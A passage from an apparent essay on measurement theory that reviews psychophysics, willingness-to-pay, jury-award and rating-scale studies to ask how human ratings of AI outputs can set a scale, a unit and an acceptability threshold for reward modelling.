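Reviewers of this experiment suspected that the wording of the instructions had caused the difference, so Foley and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 students and instructions almost identical to Zwislocki and Goodman's. One group judged five small triangles and then five very large ones, while the other judged the large ones first. The geometric mean of the judgments of the large triangles was 54 in the first group and 14 in the second. The difference for the small triangles was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

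Foley and colleagues think people start near the middle of the range of numbers they like to use, to leave room for larger and smaller items, and then try to stay consistent, so an early choice affects every later answer. Zwislocki and Goodman had noticed a similar effect in the 1980 data but considered it small. Foley and colleagues read the graphs as showing that the average answer to an 80-decibel tone varied from about 17 to about 80, depending on which tone people had heard first.

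Both sides accept that people have a rough sense of which numbers suit which magnitudes. Without it, the children and adults would probably not have agreed about the lines. But that sense is too weak to base a cut-off on. If the order of the items can change a rater's numbers fourfold, an output that scores 20 in one session could score 5 in another.

### Do people judge ratios or differences?

Even if the unit drifts, a single rater's numbers might still have the right proportions. This requires people to compare two sensations by dividing one by the other. The psychologist Warren Torgerson doubted that they can, and suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it whether the experimenter asks for a ratio or a difference.

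If people do judge ratios in one task and differences in the other, as instructed, they should rank some pairs differently in the two tasks. Suppose two weights feel like 6 and 4, and two others feel like 2 and 1. The first pair has the larger difference, 2 against 1, but the second has the larger ratio, 2 against 1.5. An experimenter can see this only by varying both weights in the pair. When people compare every weight with the same standard, ratios and differences always have the same order, so the experiments common in the 1950s could not show whether people followed both instructions.

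Mellers and colleagues asked 24 people to lift pairs of hidden weights between 20 and 290 grams. Over six sessions, each person judged all 64 pairings of eight weights, judging "ratios" of heaviness in some sessions and "differences" in others. (Researchers in this field use the quotation marks to mean the instruction rather than the arithmetic.) For 21 of the 24 people, the two kinds of judgment put the pairs in nearly the same order. One of the three exceptions had worked out that there were eight weights, numbered them from 1 to 8, and calculated the answers.

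The "ratios" also depended on the examples in the instructions. When the examples went up to "32 times as heavy", people called the heaviest weight 25 times as heavy as the lightest, on average. The average was 11 when the examples went up to 4 times, and 8.3 when they went up to 8 times on a scale where 100 meant equal. The physical ratio was 14.5 in all three cases.

Rule, Curtis and Mullin had earlier found two different orders in an experiment with the same weights, but they gave each standard to a separate group of people. Mellers and colleagues argue that the orders differed because the groups used numbers differently, as their own participants did when the examples changed.

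Birnbaum had already reanalysed nine experiments, on heaviness, loudness, pitch, darkness, the likeableness of adjectives and the positions of cities. He compared two models. In one, people divide for "ratios" and subtract for "differences", and distort numbers to the extent that earlier research had estimated. In the other, they always subtract, and turn the result into a "ratio" by a formula of roughly this form:

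"ratio" = a · e^(b · (s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the perceived values and a and b are constants. The model with subtraction alone fitted better in all nine experiments.

The instructions encourage answers that follow this formula, because they usually offer examples such as one quarter, one half, equal, twice and four times. A person who treats these as evenly spaced steps, like the points of a rating scale, will double the answer each time the perceived difference grows by one step.

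In the experiments on cities, people judged the "ratio" of how far east two American cities are. East has no zero point, so Philadelphia can't be eight times as far east as San Francisco. People gave such answers anyway, and a ratio model fitted them well. Similarly, if a rater says one essay is three times as good as another, that is not evidence that essay quality has a zero point.

The single order does not by itself prove that people subtract. Since e^(s₁ − s₂) equals e^s₁ / e^s₂, the same answers also fit a model in which people divide and the perceived values are e^s instead of s. Torgerson thought that choosing between the two models would be a decision rather than a discovery. Birnbaum got around this by asking people to compare differences, such as the distance from San Francisco to Denver and the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia. When people judge "ratios" and "differences"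 of such distances, their answers produce two distinct orders, as two different operations should. The pattern fits a model in which people first subtract positions to get distances, then divide one distance by another. A difference has a true zero, because two items can be equal, so ratios of differences are meaningful even when the positions have no zero.

This suggests that asking AI raters "how many times better is this answer?" is less useful than asking whether the improvement from one answer to another is twice as large as the improvement between two other answers. Unlike win rates, these judgments would depend directly on how large each improvement seems, and they would give the scale a unit, though still no zero.

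### Checking the arithmetic of the answers

In 1996, the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out what must be true of people's answers for them to be ratios. Suppose a listener adjusts a tone until it seems twice as loud as a first tone, then adjusts a third until it seems three times as loud as the second. Commutativity requires that tripling first and then doubling lead to the same loudness. A second property, multiplicativity, requires that the result also match a single adjustment to "six times as loud".

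Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both properties with loudness and found that listeners' judgments satisfied commutativity but violated multiplicativity. Later experiments in which people matched tones and lights gave much the same result. According to Narens's theory, commutativity and some technical conditions are enough for a ratio scale of sensation. Without multiplicativity, however, the numbers people use are not the true ratios, so "three times" may stand for a constant ratio other than 3.

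There is also a simpler explanation of why the order makes no difference. Listeners may add a fixed amount of loudness for "twice" and a larger fixed amount for "three times", which gives the same total in either order. Passing the commutativity test is therefore compatible with Birnbaum's view that people work with differences. The failure of multiplicativity is a problem for Stevens on either account, because he took the numbers at face value.

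### Measuring the acceptability of sentences

Linguists test theories of grammar partly by asking native speakers whether sentences sound acceptable. In 1996 Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed collecting these judgments by magnitude estimation instead of yes-or-no answers or a scale with a few points. They argued that a fixed scale forces people to put sentences they can tell apart into the same category, while magnitude estimation lets them make distinctions as fine as they like. Among other things, they used the method to detect how the type of verb affects the choice of auxiliary in Italian.

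Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, describe the usual procedure. The participant first gives a number to a reference sentence. If that number is 25 and the next sentence seems twice as acceptable, the participant answers 50. The instructions presuppose that "twice as acceptable" means something, which is harder to defend than "twice as loud". Loudness reaches zero when a sound becomes inaudible, but it isn't clear what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. There is also no physical quantity, like sound pressure, to plot the answers against. Defenders of the method replied that people could also express acceptability in another way, such as by drawing lines of different lengths, and that researchers could check whether the two sets of answers agreed. Agreement can show that people are consistent, but not that they are judging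 ratios, because people who consistently judged differences would also pass the check.

The linguist Jon Sprouse tested these assumptions more directly. If the answers were ratios, changing the reference sentence would multiply all of them by the same factor. In work from 2008 that Weskott and Fanselow discuss, Sprouse found that the answers to some kinds of sentence changed much more than the answers to others, possibly because repeatedly reading the same reference sentence affects how people process the sentences that follow. In 2011 Sprouse found that acceptability judgments failed the test of commutativity. Loudness judgments had passed that test, so the case for a ratio scale is weaker for acceptability than for loudness.

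The method could still be useful if its numbers contained more information than simpler judgments. Weskott and Fanselow (2011) tested this in three experiments on German word order. They compared how well magnitude estimates, ratings on a seven-point scale and yes-or-no judgments revealed differences between types of sentence. The three methods did about equally well, though under some conditions the magnitude estimates also contained extra variation unrelated to the sentences.

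Yes-or-no judgments did so well partly because researchers average them. One such judgment has only two possible values, but the average of four has five (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and the average of forty has 41. Averages can therefore distinguish a sentence that 60% of people accept from one that 80% accept. Letting people choose any number adds detail to each answer, but it also adds variation because each person uses their own unit. This is a reason to prefer asking more raters simple questions about AI outputs, at least when the aim is to compare averages.

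The yes-or-no question has another advantage, which matters more here. Each answer places the sentence above or below the judge's own line of acceptability. A magnitude estimate only gives the sentence's acceptability relative to a reference sentence, which may itself be good or bad, so a sentence can be rated twice as acceptable as the reference and still be one that nobody would use.

Even a perfect ratio scale would not show which outputs are acceptable. Zero loudness is the point at which a listener hears nothing, but knowing that point does not reveal how loud a party can get before the neighbours complain, which has to be learned from the neighbours. A rater might give 5 to a chatbot answer that recommends 20 grams of paracetamol and 10 to one that recommends 10 grams. These numbers may supply a unit, and perhaps a meaningful ratio, but a developer would not learn that both answers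 are unacceptable unless the rater answered a separate question.

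## Does asking people for a price give an absolute scale?

Magnitude estimates have no fixed unit, because nobody knows what a loudness of 10 or a quality of 10 is supposed to be, but most people know roughly what ten dollars will buy. Economists therefore often measure how much people value a thing by their willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give up to have it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applied this method to the answers of language models. The aim was to learn which improvements matter most when a model can't have all of them, not to find an acceptability threshold.

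### Why choices can't settle trade-offs between prompts

Training that improves a model on some prompts often makes it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 preference pairs during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. A developer needs a way to decide which of these trade-offs are worth making.

Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. B has two wins to A's one, but A is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2.

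Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can reliably make this decision from choices between answers to the same prompt. For example, two models might differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. Two developers could agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then prefer different models but produce identical preference datasets. An algorithm that receives the same data must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more choices of this kind doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

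The proof assumes that people choose without error. Noisy choices do provide a unit, but Whitfill and Slocum object that this unit reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much the improvement matters.

The paper's title attributes the problem to "ordinal" data, but the proof covers only comparisons between outputs for the same prompt. If asked which of the two improvements matters more, the two developers would give different answers, so an algorithm could tell them apart. Their answers would still be ordinal data, because each is a choice rather than a number.

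### Pricing the step from one answer to another

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers and showed them pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. For each pair, the labeller picked the better answer and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one, without actually paying. The resulting dataset has more than 25,000 prices, and the labellers estimated that adding a price took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. One price, 6.34, was for getting a proper list of common data structures instead of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Another, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family".

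A reward model can learn from these prices by minimising

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′. If a labeller would pay 5 for one improvement and 1 for another, the model learns score differences of 5 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum also put this squared error into DPO and called the result cardinal DPO, or CDPO.

On pairs held back from training, CDPO's error in predicting the prices was 56% lower than DPO's. The prices therefore contain information that the choices lack and that a model can learn. CDPO had an advantage in this test, since it is trained to reduce this exact error and DPO doesn't use prices.

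Predicting prices is useful only if it leads to better models, which Whitfill and Slocum tested in three ways. In the most direct test, labellers gave choices and prices for three prompts on which two models differed, and then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the model that the labeller preferred 90% of the time and DPO did so 83% of the time. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, where CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when a labeller was indifferent.)

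A simulation used a reward model in place of the labellers to supply the exact size of every improvement. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The prices people give are much less exact, so this result is closer to a best case.

The last test used the human prices to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. CDPO and DPO favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1% of the time). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its price, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of contests and DPO won 3.8%, which is a large relative gain, but both models lost almost every time.

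### A common unit without a zero

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how far a developer's preferences between models determine the scores. Two sets of scores r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number. The unit, a, is the same for all prompts, but b(x) is the arbitrary constant that each prompt has in an ordinary reward model. It cancels in the squared error above, just as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. Prices can therefore supply the common unit that training needs, but they don't supply a zero.

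Prices would give a scale with a zero point if one of the two options were no answer at all. A labeller who would pay $2 to get an answer rather than nothing values it above zero, and one who would pay to avoid getting it values it below zero. The "#NAME?" pair is close to such a comparison, because an error message is worth about as much as a blank page.

Shoppers and jurors routinely set prices of this kind. A shopper compares having a keyboard with not having it, and a juror who awards damages starts from no award. Research on both groups gives some idea of how far to trust the amounts above zero.

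### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

American juries can order a company to pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant as punishment. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, investigated why these awards vary so much. A fuller account for lawyers, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describes the experiment. (Exxon, which had an obvious interest in the subject, paid for it.)

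The team recruited 899 registered voters in Texas and gave each ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. The cases came in 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

To simulate a jury, the team drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They did this for each of the 28 versions, did it again with new juries, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In the case with the harshest punishment ratings, the middle 95% of simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. Increasing the juries to 30 people raised the correlation for dollars to 0.80, still below the correlations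 for 12-person juries using ratings.

Sunstein and colleagues explain this as magnitude estimation without a modulus. The dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no upper end, so each juror has to choose a unit. One juror's $10 million may express the same anger as another's $500,000. In support, they fitted a curve that converts punishment ratings into dollars and applied it to the juries that had only given ratings. In the typical case, these converted verdicts were about twice as close to the whole group's median award as the verdicts of juries that had named dollar amounts.

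Differences in unit may not explain all the disagreement. Jurors awarded about twice as much against large companies as against medium-sized ones, although ratings of outrage and punishment were the same for both. Jurors may therefore also have disagreed about how much money it takes to hurt a company. Labellers who price chatbot answers have a similar problem, since $5 means more to a student than to a surgeon.

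Discussion doesn't solve the problem. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people deliberated in juries of six. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had named beforehand. Sunstein expects more from a modulus, a reference item with an assigned value, which substantially improves agreement in judgments of brightness and loudness. Whitfill and Slocum tried something similar for some of their labels. They set the value of one reference improvement at 1, asked for other values relative to it, and pooled these labels with the dollar prices.

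### Orderly prices built on an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. The students first wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each one. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

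Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product was worth more to them, but not how much either was worth.

The students might have been unsure how useful a keyboard would be, so Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds with real payments. In a later experiment with auctions, bids within each group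 became more alike, but they settled around the level the first question had suggested.

Ariely and colleagues reject the comparison with a missing modulus because a loudness of 100 means nothing until an experimenter defines it, whereas people already know what other small pleasures a dollar can buy. Their results are therefore more troubling for price labels, because people couldn't use even a familiar unit consistently. The same problem appeared without money. When people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise, the length of noise they would tolerate also depended on the length mentioned in the first question.

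Prices are more informative when one person sets several of them. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. But prices for small and large benefits differ much more when the same person sets both than when different people do. A labeller who prices thousands of pairs should therefore distinguish large improvements from small ones better than thousands of labellers who price one pair each.

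### When the same improvement has two prices

*Testing Interval Independence Versus Configural Weighting Using Judgments of Strength of Preference* (Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean, 1997) asked 100 students how much they would pay for one option instead of another, as Whitfill and Slocum later did. Each option was a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. In both exchanges below, one payoff rises from $8 to $74, which raises the average payoff by $33.

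| Exchange | Payoff common to both gambles | Average price offered |
|---|---|---|
| ($8, $100) for ($74, $100) | $100 | $44 |
| ($6, $8) for ($6, $74) | $6 | $24 |

Across three such contrasts, 86 of the 100 students offered more on average when the common payoff was $100 than when it was $6.

Birnbaum and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to the worse payoff in a gamble, about 0.63 against 0.37 for the better one. The first exchange raises the worse payoff, the $8, so it counts for more than the second, where the new $74 is the better payoff. If they are right, the prices may be accurate, and the first exchange really is worth more to people. But then an improvement has no fixed price. Making an answer friendlier may be worth a lot if its medical advice is sound and very little if the dose it recommends is fatal, so labellers have to price whole answers rather than a list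 of typical flaws.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that prices measure differences in value. On average, the students would pay $17.15 to play ($48, $60) rather than ($46, $56), and $2.90 to play ($46, $56) rather than ($12, $96), so they should have offered about $20 to play the first gamble rather than the last. They offered $6.58. Averaging across students with different tastes accounts for part of the discrepancy. Of the 41 students who ranked the three gambles in this order, 12 showed the same inconsistency and 23 did not.

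Birnbaum and colleagues suspect that people pay extra when they are sure of their choice. For example, the gamble ($48, $60) beats ($46, $56) on both payoffs, so the choice is easy even though the average gain is only $3. Whitfill and Slocum turned to prices because win rates mix how sure people are with how much they care, but prices may have some of the same problem. A developer could check by asking labellers to price the difference between each pair of three answers to the same prompt. The prices of the two smaller differences should add up to the price of the largest.

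### What normalising can repair

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which gives all labellers' prices the same spread. If one labeller prices two improvements at $1 and $5, and another prices them at $20 and $100, both have prices of 0.5 and 2.5 after the division. This corrects for labellers who use different units, which was the main problem with the jurors, and for a starting number that multiplies all of a person's later prices by the same factor. In the experiment with 10 and 50 cents, the ratios between people's prices for short and long noises were about the same whichever amount they had considered first.

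The correction is valid only if the labellers judged similar material. If one had mostly seen medical errors and another mostly spelling mistakes, equalising the spread would make the spelling mistakes look as important as the medical errors. Only one labeller priced each pair in the training data, so we can't tell from those data whether two people would agree on a price. Whitfill and Slocum report a "congruence" of about 67% between labellers on a small separate set, but they don't say whether this refers to the prices or only to which answer was better.

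Starting points can also add to prices instead of multiplying them. In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 90 students said how much they would need to be paid to hear noises of three lengths. Half began with the shortest noise and half with the longest.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

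Every average price was $1.77 to $1.99 higher when people started with the shortest noise. Dividing the prices can't remove this difference, because the longest noise costs 1.9 times as much as the shortest in the first row and 2.6 times as much in the second, and those ratios stay the same whatever number the prices are divided by. Division also can't remove the inconsistencies that Birnbaum and colleagues found, because those inconsistencies occur among a single person's prices.

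The order of people's prices was more stable than the amounts. This is a reason to ask labellers which of two improvements, on different prompts, they would rather have. Enough of these choices would determine the trade-off in Whitfill and Slocum's proof without any dollar amounts.

Labellers could give the scale a zero by pricing each answer against no answer. Dividing the prices by their standard deviation would not move that zero, since this changes no price's sign. But a starting point that added $2 to every price could still lift a worthless answer above zero. And a user might pay 50 cents for an answer that a hospital would never allow its chatbot to give.

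## What does a rating on a fixed set of categories measure?

A hospital could skip prices and ask doctors to sort its chatbot's answers into a few ordered categories, such as "unusable", "needs major changes", "needs minor changes" and "ready to send". Unlike a price, these categories describe the decision the hospital has to make. But a rating of "needs minor changes" depends on the doctor's idea of a minor change as well as on the answer, and the four categories may cover unequal ranges of quality. Psychologists have focused mostly on how categories are spaced, but the position of a single boundary matters more for deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

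### Piles that seem equally far apart

The simplest approach is to ask judges to make the steps equal themselves. In the method of equal-appearing intervals, a judge sorts items into a fixed number of piles so that neighbouring piles seem equally far apart. The psychologist Kate Hevner compared this method with two others around 1930 in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*. She had 370 people sort 72 specimens of handwriting into eleven piles, from A for the best to K for the worst, and used each specimen's median pile as its scale value. The same people also ranked 20 of the specimens and compared them in all 190 possible pairs.

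Hevner used Thurstone's law to turn the rankings and the comparisons into scales, and plotting one scale against the other gave a straight line. Plotting the piles against either scale gave a curve, so piles that were supposed to be equally far apart were unequally spaced on both. Hevner trusted the comparisons more, partly because their scale reproduced the observed win rates to within 2.4 percentage points on average, while nobody had a similar check for the piles. The agreement between rankings and comparisons is weaker evidence, since Hevner analysed both with the same formula.

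One cause of the curve is the limited number of piles. Thurstone, in *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals* (1929), asked 101 people to sort cards with 68 to 198 dots into ten piles by how dense the dots looked. Someone may want to put an unusually dense card in pile 12 but has to use pile 10. Cards therefore collected in the end piles. The sparsest cards went into the lowest pile in 246 of 404 sortings. Five-star ratings have the same limit, because a rater who has given a good answer five stars cannot rate a superb one higher.

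Judges may also try to fill the piles evenly, regardless of the instructions. In Thurstone's experiment, apparent density rose with the logarithm of the number of dots, as a well-known law of perception predicted. But the numbers of dots on the cards also rose by equal ratios, so sorting the cards into ten piles of equal size would have produced the same result. Thurstone advised researchers to use paired comparisons instead whenever they could. That same year, he and Ernest Chave relied on equal-appearing intervals in *The Measurement of Attitude*, though they admitted they were "not at all sure" the method was correct.

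### Estimating the boundaries from the data

Hevner called for a way to use the variation in people's judgments to correct the spacing, and several psychologists later developed one, the method of successive intervals. It keeps the ordered categories, but judges don't have to make them equal. The analyst estimates where each category begins.

Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, set out the model formally. As in Thurstone's law, the impressions an item makes follow a normal curve around the item's value, v. The judge picks category k or a higher one whenever the impression is above a boundary, bₖ. If the standard deviation of the impressions is the unit of the scale, then

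P(rating at or above category k) = Φ(v − bₖ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. An item exactly on the boundary gets a rating of k or higher half the time.

Suppose many doctors who share the same boundaries rate two answers, with these results:

| | "Needs major changes" or better | "Needs minor changes" or better | "Ready to send" |
|---|---|---|---|
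| Answer A | 50% | 31% | 7% |
| Answer B | 84% | 69% | 31% |

Reading the normal table backwards turns the first row into 0, −0.5 and −1.5, which are answer A's value minus each boundary. If A has a value of 0, the boundaries are at 0, 0.5 and 1.5. "Needs minor changes" covers a range of 1.0, twice the range of "needs major changes". The second row becomes 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding these to the boundaries gives 1.0 in all three columns, so answer B has a value of 1.0.

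That agreement is a test of the model. Stevens had mocked such methods as a "rope trick" that turns an ordinal scale into an interval scale by assuming a normal curve. Adams and Messick replied that an analyst can always choose boundaries that make one item's ratings fit a normal curve, but the same boundaries must work for every other item, and often they won't. Items may differ in how much their impressions vary, which stretches or shrinks all of an item's distances by the same factor, but the ratio between two gaps, here 0.5 to 1.0, must be the same for each item. The test requires at least three boundaries, so it can't be used on yes-or-no ratings. If the analyst allows impressions to follow any curve, every set of ratings fits and only the order of the boundaries is known.

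The origin is still arbitrary, as it is with comparisons, but the scale now contains boundaries as well as answers, and the distance between an answer and a boundary doesn't depend on the origin. If the hospital is willing to use answers that need only minor changes, it can set the boundary between those answers and worse ones to zero. Answer B then scores 0.5 and answer A scores −0.5, and the sign shows which side of the boundary each one is on.

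### Lenient and strict judges

Doctors won't all have the same boundaries. Suppose two doctors perceive answer B in the same way, with a value of 1.0, and the hospital asks each whether it is acceptable. The lenient doctor's boundary is at 0.5, so the chance of acceptance is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The strict doctor's boundary is at 1.5, so the chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

Their paired comparisons could still be identical, because the boundary doesn't affect which answer a doctor prefers. If each doctor's impressions of the two answers vary independently, each doctor will prefer B to A with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

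A single rating therefore depends on both the quality of the answer and the position of the judge's boundary. Pooling judges can hide differences between their boundaries. With equal numbers of lenient and strict doctors, the overall acceptance rate for answer B is 50%, the same as for a group of doctors who all have boundaries at 1.0. In the mixed group, most of the lenient doctors accept the answer and most of the strict ones don't, whereas in the other group every doctor finds it borderline. The hospital can tell the groups apart if each doctor rates several of the same answers, since the lenient doctors will accept more of them.

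### Why psychologists tried to remove the boundary

Researchers who study hearing and vision call this boundary the criterion. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise that sometimes contains a faint tone and says "yes" or "no" on each trial. By the 1950s it was clear that the answers depended on more than hearing, because listeners said "yes" more often when they expected a tone or when the experimenter rewarded them well for catching one.

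Signal detection theory separates these influences. The listener's ability to hear the tone is the distance between the impressions made by noise alone and by noise with a tone. The criterion is the point above which the listener says "yes". In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (Tanner, 1961), an ideal observer says "yes" when the impression is at least W times as likely to come from noise with a tone as from noise alone. W depends on what the observer is trying to achieve.

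The same rule applies to a doctor who has to accept or reject a chatbot's answers. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and the doctor's impressions of them average 1 and −1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. If accepting a bad answer is as harmful as rejecting a good one, W is 1 and the best boundary is 0, halfway between the two averages. If accepting a bad answer is nine times as harmful, W is 9 and the best boundary moves up to 1.1.

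| | Equal costs | False acceptance costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 84% | 46% |
| Bad answers accepted | 16% | 2% |
| Good answer preferred to a bad one | 92% | 92% |

The doctor perceives the answers equally well in both columns, and only the first two rows differ. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) discusses similar yes-or-no decisions in medicine, justice and public safety, where lives are often at stake.

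People's boundaries also move in practice, both in yes-or-no tasks and on scales with several categories. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* describes two experiments in which researchers made people more or less willing to report a target. One experiment offered only "seen" and "unseen", and the other offered four levels, from no experience to a clear one.

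Experimenters adopted forced choice to remove the criterion from measurements of hearing or sight, just as paired comparison removes a rater's standard of acceptability. In a hearing test, a tone occurs in one of two intervals, and the listener has to say which. Forced choice can introduce a preference for one position, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that a listener who favours one interval will seem to hear better when the tone is in that interval. Similarly, a rater comparing AI outputs may tend to pick the answer on the left, and developers can largely cancel this by swapping the answers' positions.

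Forced choice also relies less on memory. Tanner describes experiments in which every interval contained a loud tone and the signal was a small addition to it. A listener who heard two intervals could compare them directly, but a listener who heard one had to remember how loud the tone was without the addition. A cut-off that varies from trial to trial has the same effect as extra noise. In the doctor's case, if the cut-off varies with a standard deviation of 1, the acceptance rate for an answer 1.0 above the average cut-off falls from 84% to 76%.

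Removing the criterion usually helps someone studying hearing, but even there it can remove something of interest. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, agree that criteria can mislead researchers who study consciousness, since a person who reports seeing nothing may mean only that a stimulus was weak compared with the others. But they argue that a fixation on avoiding criteria can also mislead. Their argument applies more strongly to a hospital, which needs to know which answers its doctors would accept given the harm a bad answer can do, because the criterion is part of that judgment.

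Asking for a verdict may affect other ratings, however. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes experiments from 2026 in which people reproduced the strength of what they had seen. When they also had to say on some trials whether a stimulus had appeared at all, their reproductions showed biases that did not come from perception. People who give AI output both a quality score and a verdict might likewise shift their scores to match the verdict, so a developer who needs both could collect them in separate sessions.

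### Predicting choices from ratings of forty foods

If ratings contain information about distances, they should predict comparisons. Thurstone tested this in the early 1950s by asking several hundred men to rate forty foods. For each food, they ticked one of nine phrases expressing degrees of like and dislike, and the whole list took less than five minutes. They also said what they would choose from each of 16 menus, such as lists of desserts or vegetables.

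Thurstone used successive intervals to predict the share of men who would choose each item on a menu, and compared 56 predictions with the actual choices. The largest error was between 3 and 4 percentage points, except on a menu offering only roast beef and fried chicken, where it was 8. Most ratings of each food were in the top two categories, which Thurstone thought were too coarse to separate the two foods well.

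The predictions used the spread of each food's ratings as well as its average, because spread affects choices from a longer list. Thurstone gave the example of an election in which one candidate inspires both enthusiasm and hatred, while two others are equally popular on average but provoke no strong feelings. The divisive candidate gets about half the votes, and the other two get a quarter each. Similarly, a chatbot answer that half the raters love and half find unacceptable could win against two others. Ratings would show how many people found the winner unacceptable, which its share of the votes would not.

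Thurstone's success shows that a few minutes of rating can replace many comparisons, at least for familiar foods. It is weaker evidence that ratings show whether a food is acceptable, because the predicted choices depend on the differences between foods, not on where the category boundaries lie. The survey therefore did not test whether a man who ticked a phrase for mild dislike would refuse the food if served it.

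### Are the intervals equal?

Many researchers average the category numbers directly, without estimating the category boundaries. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) describes a long dispute over this practice. The psychologist Norman Anderson defended ratings as interval measurements, while critics insist that ratings give only an order. The paper notes that very few people have tested either position for emotions.

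They had done so themselves in three experiments with 110 students in all. In the first, described in *Metric scales for emotion measurement* (Junge and Reisenzein, 2016), 37 students used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how pleasant 12 pictures were and how disgusting 12 others were. The students then compared the pictures in pairs, saying which was more pleasant or disgusting and by how much, from "just barely more" to "extremely more". The analysis estimated the boundaries between these answers from the data, as the method of successive intervals does, so it did not assume that the answers were equally spaced.

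Junge and Reisenzein first checked whether the differences fitted an interval scale. If four pictures have values of 1, 4, 5 and 6, the gap between the first and second (3) is larger than the gap between the third and fourth (1). The gap between the first and third (4) must then be larger than the gap between the second and fourth (2), because both statements are true exactly when the two middle values add up to more than the two outer ones. If a student's judgments often break this rule, no set of values can represent them.

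People make mistakes, so the researchers simulated 10,000 sets of answers for each student, using that student's scale values and amount of random error. A student failed if the real answers broke the rule much more often than the simulated ones. Between 71% and 97% of students passed, depending on the emotion. Even those who passed got only about 60 to 70% of the test cases right, but the simulated answers did little better. These students' judgments are therefore compatible with an interval scale and a good deal of noise, but they don't prove that such a scale exists.

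Junge and Reisenzein then checked the ratings of the students who had passed. If their ratings had equal intervals, plotting them against the scale from the comparisons should give a straight line, apart from random error. Only 44% passed this test for pleasantness and 23% for disgust. In a second experiment with quiz facts, 20% passed for surprise and 46% for amusement. Junge and Reisenzein concluded that about 70% of the students in the first experiment could not give interval ratings. The true share may be higher, because each test used only about a dozen items and could easily have missed smaller distortions.

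Students did better when they rated the pictures by laying out prints of all 12 along a one-metre ruler, where they could rearrange them. In this task, 75% passed for pleasantness and 57% for disgust. Practice may have helped, since this task came last, but students could also adjust the gaps while looking at all the pictures.

These results concern feelings about pictures and quiz facts, and ratings of AI outputs may behave differently. Still, there is little reason to assume that rating categories are equally spaced when a developer can estimate the boundaries between them. The comparisons could not show the point at which an emotion was absent, so Junge and Reisenzein took it from the ratings, whose lowest value meant that a picture evoked no emotion. They used this labelled point even though they distrusted the spacing of the ratings.

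### Why one boundary is enough to accept or reject

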